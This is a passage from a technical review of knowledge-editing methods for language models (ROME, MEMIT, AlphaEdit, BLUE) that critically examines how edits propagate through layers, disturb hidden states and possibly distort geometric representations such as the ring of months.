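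They conclude that an edit amplifies a signal at the subject's position, and that attention in later layers then focuses on this signal, which overrides the old fact without erasing it. If so, the model can still use the old fact when answering questions that depend on it, which would explain why edits often fail to carry over to their logical consequences. Any prompt that mentions the subject also produces a strong signal that can displace other information, as in the Louvre test. If different edits rely on the same weights, their side effects are more likely to add up.

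*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) also supports the claim that the old fact survives. It studied Llama-3 8B after ROME and MEMIT edits, using added text that makes the model return to its old answer. Copying residual stream vectors from a run with this text into a run without it made the old answer more probable than the new one, mainly when the vectors came from the last token in later layers.

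The old fact's survival somewhere in the model is not surprising, though, because an edit changes only one layer or a few, and many facts seem to be stored in other layers. The result doesn't show that the edited layer keeps the old fact. A ROME edit adds $\delta$ to the layer's old output for the subject, and whether that counts as overwriting the old fact or suppressing it depends on what $\delta$ cancels.

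Holmov and colleagues also ran ROME with the mask active during editing, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights, but more than a third of edits succeeded without them. The size of the signal in GPT-2 XL may also not be typical. Single ROME edits raised the model's average perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and a few raised it above a million. These jumps resemble the collapses caused by an error in the released ROME code. That error can't account for the whole effect, because MEMIT edits showed the same pattern of attention and barely changed perplexity.

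The reliance on attention may not be limited to weight editing. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) measured how much each module supported the old and new answers under four methods, one of which puts the new fact in the prompt instead of changing weights. Under all four, attention in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the shift towards the new answer. A model normally uses attention to bring information about a subject to the end of the prompt, so a new fact would have to take that route however it entered. The study also found that MLPs in the middle layers help suppress the old answer, a larger role than Holmov and colleagues give them.

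### Edits to several layers

The shares of a MEMIT edit all point in the direction computed for the last edited layer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, examined what happens to these shares on the way up. For a small change $\delta_l$ at layer $l$, the change at the last edited layer $L$ is approximately

$$J_{l \to L}\,\delta_l$$

where the Jacobian $J_{l\to L}$ describes how the layers in between transform small changes. A share arrives pointing the way MEMIT intended only if $\delta_l$ is an eigenvector of this matrix with a positive eigenvalue, and nothing in the method ensures that.

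Liu and colleagues measured the directions of the changes during 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the change written at layer 4 reached layer 8, its average cosine with the intended direction was 0.34, an angle of about 70 degrees. The cosine was 0.41 for changes written at layer 5, 0.54 for layer 6 and 0.72 for layer 7. MEMIT partly corrects for this by measuring how much of the intended change is still missing before it edits each layer. But the correction applies to the edited subject, so it doesn't remove any component perpendicular to the intended direction that has leaked to other subjects.

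Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, tested how much each layer's share of the residual helps the edit. They replaced one layer's MLP output with MEMIT's target output for that layer and measured the gain in the new answer's probability. The gain was close to 1 at the last edited layer but below 0.1 at the first, in all three models. When they computed a separate residual for each layer, the gain was close to 1 everywhere. They attribute the difference to inaccurate residuals, but size must contribute too, because the first of five layers receives only a fifth of the full residual.

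Their alternative, BLUE, edits only the first and last of the usual layers and computes a residual for each. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3 8B, it raised MEMIT's editing success from 65.7% to 99.6% and its neighbourhood score from 51.6% to 83.8%, not far below the unedited model's. With AlphaEdit in GPT-J, where the original method already did well, the neighbourhood score did not improve. The estimate that spreading an edit over $L$ layers cuts the disturbance to $1/L$ assumed that every layer's share contributes fully to the edit. BLUE's results suggest that the shares often don't. But BLUE changes both the targets and the number of layers, so the results don't show which change matters more.

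*FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) measured the effects of altered keys in the higher layers. Ten parties each use AlphaEdit to write 500 facts into their own copy of GPT-2 XL. A server then combines the updates with a formula that gives exactly the same result as writing all 5,000 facts into one copy, provided that all parties' keys come from the same model state. This condition fails when five layers are edited, because each party's changes to the lower layers alter the higher layers' keys differently.

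The relative difference between the combined and central updates was 0.45. When only layer 17 was edited, it fell to 0.018, so nearly all of the 0.45 difference came from the altered keys. This large difference in the weights had only a small effect on answers. With five layers edited, the combined model gave the new answer for 94.7% of edits, compared with 97.1% for central editing, and it kept slightly more of its answers about neighbouring subjects.

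The effects of several layers can also combine in a way that no single layer reveals. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* *bad*, saved the five layer updates from 1,000 MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and applied them to the original model in different combinations. The outcome was how the model weighs evidence. For 174 facts that no edit had touched, Anand gave the model a passage that contradicted what it remembered and computed

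$$\log P(\text{passage's answer}) - \log P(\text{remembered answer})$$

An unedited model relies on such a passage much more for some facts than for others, so these values are widely spread. Editing narrowed the spread, so the model's reliance on the passage varied less from fact to fact. For passages that made a plain false claim, the table gives the spread after editing as a fraction of the spread before editing.

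| Change to the model | Spread after ÷ spread before |
|---|---|
| All five layer updates | 0.62 |
| Any four of the five | 0.79–0.85 |
| Any one alone | 0.97–1.03 |
| Random noise matched in size | 0.98 |

The five separate effects add up to about 0.03, compared with 0.38 for the full update. Each layer may amplify the changes made below it, but the results fit equally well with a simpler account in which the layers contribute equal amounts that add up, and the spread is proportional to the cube of the total. One layer would then produce 1/125 of the full effect and four layers about half of it, close to what Anand found. An update applied alone also receives keys from unedited layers below, which are not the keys MEMIT computed it for.

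The noise control is more decisive, because it shows that the size of the change alone doesn't produce the effect. Anand also measured how poorly the model's confidence separated its right decisions from its wrong ones. MEMIT increased this error by 0.102, while noise of the same size increased it by 0.005. Even noise strong enough to cut the score on the MMLU exam from 62.8% to 37.3% increased the error by only 0.088, while MEMIT left the exam score at 60.5%. Random noise differs from an edit both in the keys it affects and in the directions it writes to, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

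These results do not directly measure lost facts. In a further test, the model read one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document before answering each question. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after the MEMIT edits, but the individual scores did not predict which answers would be wrong. Anand describes this as a stress test because every question came with conflicting documents. The study used 20,000 samples to estimate the covariance instead of the usual 100,000.

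### Movement of hidden states

Many studies show that editing shifts a model's hidden states, its internal vectors at each layer, and cite this shift to explain the damage. They often use t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions so that similar ones lie close together. Li and colleagues plotted the states for 1,000 factual prompts before and after editing and found that BLUE, which modifies existing editing methods, shifted them less than the unmodified methods did. BLUE also preserved more knowledge, but this doesn't show that the smaller shift was the reason. Distances in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, and the plot doesn't show whether later layers respond to the shift. A change common to all states could separate the points before editing from those after it even if the model's answers stayed the same.

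Measuring changes relative to the normal variation in each direction is more precise. Ren and colleagues found that larger relative changes went with worse results as editing continued. The rank correlation between relative change and the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same was −0.91 for ROME and −0.73 for MEMIT, but 0.03 for AlphaEdit. The reported significance levels correspond to only nine data points per method, and almost anything that grows over a series of edits will correlate with falling scores.

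Long series of edits also change the balance between layers. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3 8B, the output of those layers made up a much larger part of the residual stream. It calls this "importance hacking", a shortcut by which edited layers override the rest of the model. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that the outputs of later layers shrink at the same time. Because normalisation gives the stream a fixed length, the edited layers' larger output could weaken every other signal on every prompt, including prompts whose keys overlap little with any edit. To confirm this, researchers would have to scale that output back down and see whether the lost facts return.

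An edit can disturb later layers even when measurements of the weight matrix stay the same. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) multiply the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates its outputs without changing their length. This leaves the norm of the weights and their condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value, exactly the same. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a series of random rotations, but a random rotation would send almost every value in the wrong direction, and the later layers could hardly use the result. Their editor chooses its rotation by least squares so that old outputs change as little as possible. This is a more likely reason than the stable norm and condition number for why their models kept about 96% of their general abilities.

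## Damage to the geometry of related concepts

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* that editing does harm by changing the relative positions of related entities' hidden states. Shifting the hidden states for all twelve months by the same amount would preserve their relative positions. They hypothesize that a model places related entities on a shared shape, such as a ring for the months, and that moving one entity in an edit deforms the shape for all of them. They call this representation shattering, and expect it to be worse the further apart the old and new answers lie on the shape.

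Good evidence supports the idea that models arrange related concepts in geometric shapes. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together in text depends only on how many months apart they are. They proved that this symmetry leads word embedding models, which give each word one vector, to arrange the months in a circle. Language models have similar circles. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that similar geometry can arise even when a model learns isolated facts.

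To measure the damage, Nishi and colleagues compute the distance between every pair of entities before and after an edit:

$$R = \frac{\|D_* - D_\varnothing\|_F}{\|D_\varnothing\|_F}$$

The matrix $D_\varnothing$ holds the distances in the unedited model, and $D_*$ holds those in the edited one. Shifting every entity by the same vector gives $R = 0$. Collapsing them all to a single point gives $R = 1$, but so does doubling every distance, which preserves the shape. $R$ alone therefore can't distinguish changes of scale from changes of shape.

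### A model trained on invented rings

Nishi and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a small transformer that they trained from scratch on invented facts. It had two layers and a residual stream of 24 dimensions. They arranged 2,048 entities, each a single token, in three random cyclic orders. In each order, an entity had eight relations, one for each neighbour up to four steps away in either direction, for a total of 24 relations. The training text consisted of random walks that alternated between entities and relations.

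Before any edit, the model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the cyclic order. It did about as well on facts that appeared only in reverse during training, and it correctly answered 79% to 94% of questions that chained two relations in a new combination. The outputs of its second attention layer formed rings that matched the cyclic orders.

Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to edit one fact at a time in the first MLP. They took the edited fact from one order, had ROME use facts from a second order to limit side effects, and used the third only for testing. They rotated the orders through these roles. Some edits corrected a fact the model had learned wrongly. Others replaced a right answer with a wrong one between one and four steps away on the ring, with 25 edits for each distance. The table gives the average change in recall, in percentage points.

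| ROME edit | Edited order | Retained order | Test order | $R$, test order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a wrong fact | −22.0 | −22.6 | −21.8 | – |
| False answer, 1 step away | −1.5 | −1.9 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| False answer, 2 steps away | −67.0 | −66.7 | −67.0 | 21.9 |
| False answer, 3 steps away | −77.1 | −75.5 | −76.1 | 26.5 |
| False answer, 4 steps away | −77.9 | −75.4 | −77.9 | 28.7 |

The values of $R$ are probably percentages. If they were plain ratios, a value of 22 would mean that the distances had grown at least 21-fold, which is unlikely because normalisation limits the size of the attention module's inputs.

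Even edits that corrected a fact reduced the model's recall by more than a fifth, so contradicting the other facts on the ring explains at most part of the harm. Accuracy on chained relations fell further, by 30 to 32 points.

Across the corrective edits, $R$ and the average loss of accuracy were closely correlated ($r^2 = 0.905$), but this doesn't establish that the deformed ring caused the errors. Only one MLP and the output layer come after the second attention layer, so almost any edit that changes many answers has to change these vectors too. The correlation would therefore be high even if the deformed ring and the errors had a common cause.

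Other editors did less damage but showed the same jump between one step and two. PMET, like AlphaEdit, is a closed-form editor that builds on MEMIT. The table covers only the test order.

| Editor | Recall, corrections | Recall, 1 step | Recall, 2 steps | Recall, 3 steps | Recall, 4 steps | $R$, 2 steps | $R$, 3 steps | $R$, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −21.8 | −1.8 | −67.0 | −76.1 | −77.9 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 28.7 |
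| MEMIT | −6.5 | −1.2 | −51.9 | −64.0 | −70.3 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.8 | −0.9 | −47.5 | −59.6 | −66.1 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| PMET | −2.0 | −1.0 | −43.4 | −44.3 | −52.7 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Beyond two steps, distortion grows with distance only for ROME, although Nishi and colleagues write that it does so for every editor. With MEMIT and AlphaEdit, $R$ was lower at four steps than at three, while recall dropped by about another six points. The same $R$ also doesn't imply the same loss across editors. At two steps, MEMIT distorted the distances about a third as much as ROME but caused more than three quarters as much loss.

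### The jump between one step and two

Nearly all of the increase in distortion came between the first step and the second. These edits moved an answer at most four steps, a tiny part of a ring of 2,048 entities, where the farthest entity is 1,024 steps away. If distortion grew steadily with distance, those four steps would cover only the start of a long rise.

The shape of the ring can't explain this. If neighbours are evenly spaced, entities two steps apart are at most twice as far apart as neighbours, however the ring bends, but $R$ rose twelvefold. Answer margins alone can't explain it either. They could make accuracy drop suddenly once a disturbance passes a threshold, but $R$ is computed directly from the vectors, with no threshold.

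A more likely cause is the way the editor computes its target value. Gradient descent adjusted the value for at least 5 and at most 500 steps, and stopped once the model predicted the new entity. The next entity on the ring is probably already a close second choice, so a few steps would be enough to make it the first. An entity further along could take many more. At each step, the optimiser, Adam, typically changes each number by no more than about its learning rate, which was 0.001. Five steps can therefore change each number by about 0.005 and 500 steps by about 0.5, so some residuals could be a hundred times as long as others. The 500-step limit might also explain the plateau, if many of the edits to entities three and four places along the ring came close to it. Comparing the lengths of the residuals at each distance would test this explanation.

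The plateau may also have a geometric explanation. To keep 2,048 entities apart in 24 dimensions, the ring may have to bend so sharply that entities four steps apart along the ring are hardly further from each other than entities two steps apart.

This confound affects the whole argument because an edit over a longer distance usually needs a larger residual. A larger residual does more damage under every explanation of interference, whether or not that explanation involves a shared shape.

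### A model with little room

The hypothesis doesn't easily explain why the damage was equal in all three orders. Two entities that are neighbours in one order are usually far apart in the others. If an edit mainly deformed the ring containing its fact, the other two rings should have been damaged less. The averages show that the damage was widespread, but not whether it was greatest for the edited entity's neighbours.

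In such a small model, which had to store 49,152 facts, ordinary key overlap would cause general damage. If its MLPs had four times as many hidden units as the residual stream has dimensions, the usual ratio in the code Nishi and colleagues adapted, its keys had 96 dimensions. The typical key would then receive about 10% of an edit's residual, compared with 1.25% in GPT-2 XL. That could be why one edit lowered recall by 67 points in this model, while a single ROME edit lowered GPT-2 XL's neighbourhood score by less than 3.

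The model may not have stored its facts in the first MLP. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer that learned random facts about many subjects. Each subject's embedding, the vector for its token, held a sum of vectors for all of its answers, and the MLP only selected the answer that fitted the relation. When they suitably reset the embeddings, the MLP worked on entirely new facts without retraining.

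If the invented rings work this way, ROME was rewriting a selector that every entity uses, and this would cause widespread errors even if the embeddings kept their arrangement. Nishi and colleagues checked that their model suited ROME. Causal tracing showed that the first MLP played a larger role than the second, and prompts with the same answer in the same order had similar keys and values, while an unrelated fact had clearly different ones. Both results could also occur with a selector. The second result also means that overlap partly follows the ring in this model, because prompts with the same answer start from nearby entities.

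### Months, cities and countries

Nishi and colleagues tested the hypothesis in a real language model by using MEMIT to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct false facts about the months. A typical prompt was "January is followed eight months later by the month of", for which the right answer is September. The edits moved the answer one, two or three months earlier. For each of these distances, they made 36 edits in batches of four, covering twelve starting months and offsets of eight, nine and ten months. As the distance grew, the ring of months became more distorted and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, gradually declined.

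The proposed cause does not explain the exam result well. A distorted ring of months could explain mistakes about dates, but is unlikely to explain mistakes in chemistry or law. General damage from larger updates would explain both the lower scores and the distorted ring. The edits also conflict with one another. If MEMIT wrote at the month, as it normally does at the subject, the three edits for each month had separately computed targets for the same key.

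The model also probably doesn't use this ring to count months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, which also represents months on a circle. To find the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary addition and then converts 14 to February. Copying the relevant part of the internal state from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". The same 28 neurons in layer 18 do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

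At the end of the prompt, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. Nishi and colleagues also measured their ring at the end of the prompt, at layer 19, where it first became clearly visible. If Llama 3 works in the same way, that ring is part of the calculation's output. An edit that led to wrong sums would then distort the ring without first damaging any stored arrangement of the months. Two better tests would be to measure the circle at the position of the month itself, where it appears throughout the network, and to check whether the edited model can still add 6 and 8.

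Nishi and colleagues repeated the month edits in Mamba 2.8B, a language model that uses a recurrent state instead of attention. Distortion again grew with distance, so the effect doesn't depend on attention. They did not measure Mamba's exam performance because the model had not been trained to follow instructions.

Their last test covered 25 cities in five European countries. They expected the vectors in GPT-2 XL to form a tree, with cities branching from countries, but found no clear tree, so they used distances between the vectors themselves. For each city, they made one ROME edit that moved it to the nearest wrong country and another that moved it to the farthest. On average, $R$ was 1.15 times as large for the farther move.

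This is a small effect, and an average of ratios tends to exaggerate it. If the farther move doubled $R$ for half the cities and halved it for the rest, the average ratio would be 1.25 even though there was no overall tendency. In the two Paris edits that Nishi and colleagues plotted, all the cities and countries also collapsed inwards, which is surprising after a single edit. The prompts had the form "Paris is a city in the country of", with a short subject at the start. The error in ROME's released code wrecked GPT-2 XL on this kind of prompt, so the collapse could be an artefact if they used that version.

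### Telling shape from overlap

Nishi and colleagues do not claim a formal proof, and most of their results would also follow from key overlap. Let $p_i$ be the whitened overlap between the edited key and the key of entity $i$. The edit moves that entity's value by $p_i\,\delta$, so the distance $d_{ij}$ between the values of two entities changes by a limited amount:

$$|d^*_{ij} - d_{ij}| \;\le\; |p_i - p_j|\;\|\delta\|$$

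Overlap therefore distorts the shape whenever it differs between entities, and the maximum distortion grows with the length of the residual. This bound holds only at the edited layer.

*ManiEdit*, by Liu and colleagues, cites the shattering result and aims to preserve the manifold, the curved surface near which a model's keys lie. But its penalty for disturbing the manifold is the same as MEMIT's, apart from a constant factor. That penalty uses the covariance of the keys, which does not record which entity is where, so shuffling the months around their ring would leave it unchanged.

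In Ren and colleagues' measurements, the directions in which hidden states vary most stayed fairly stable early in a series of edits, while those with little variation deteriorated quickly. $R$ uses ordinary distances, so it depends mainly on the high-variance directions and could stay low even if the low-variance directions changed a great deal.

If the shattering hypothesis is right, damage should follow the structure of the concepts. Entities near the edited one on the ring should be damaged most, even when their keys overlap with its key no more than other keys do. A longer move should also do more damage than a shorter one, even when the residuals are equally long.

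An experiment on the invented rings could distinguish between the two accounts. Researchers could edit the same fact several times, each time starting from the original model, with false answers 2, 20, 200 and 1,000 steps away. They would scale the residuals to the same length and keep only the facts for which every edit succeeded by a similar margin. *MANCE* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from hidden states, uses this kind of matching in its hypothesis, which compares interventions that stay on a model's manifold with unrestricted ones that have an equal effect on the target concept. In the ring experiment, the key and the overlaps would be the same at every distance, so every other entity's value would move equally far. Damage should therefore rise steadily with distance if shattering occurs, but not if key overlap is the only cause.

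The second step would be to record which entities the model gets wrong. *RippleBench* (2025) plots the average change in a model's knowledge against semantic distance from the target of an intervention. Here, the distance would be the number of steps from the edited entity on the ring. Researchers could compare entities with equal whitened overlap. The three random orders act as a control because an entity next to the edited one in the first order may be hundreds of steps away in the second.

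To test whether the distorted shape itself causes the errors, which neither step would show, researchers could leave the weights alone and add vectors directly to the entities' hidden states. In one condition, every entity would receive the same vector, which preserves the distances between them. In the other, each would receive a vector of the same length but in its own random direction, which distorts the ring. If the shape matters, the second condition should do much more harm. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to repeat the first condition with many different vectors, because later layers are far more sensitive to some directions than to others.
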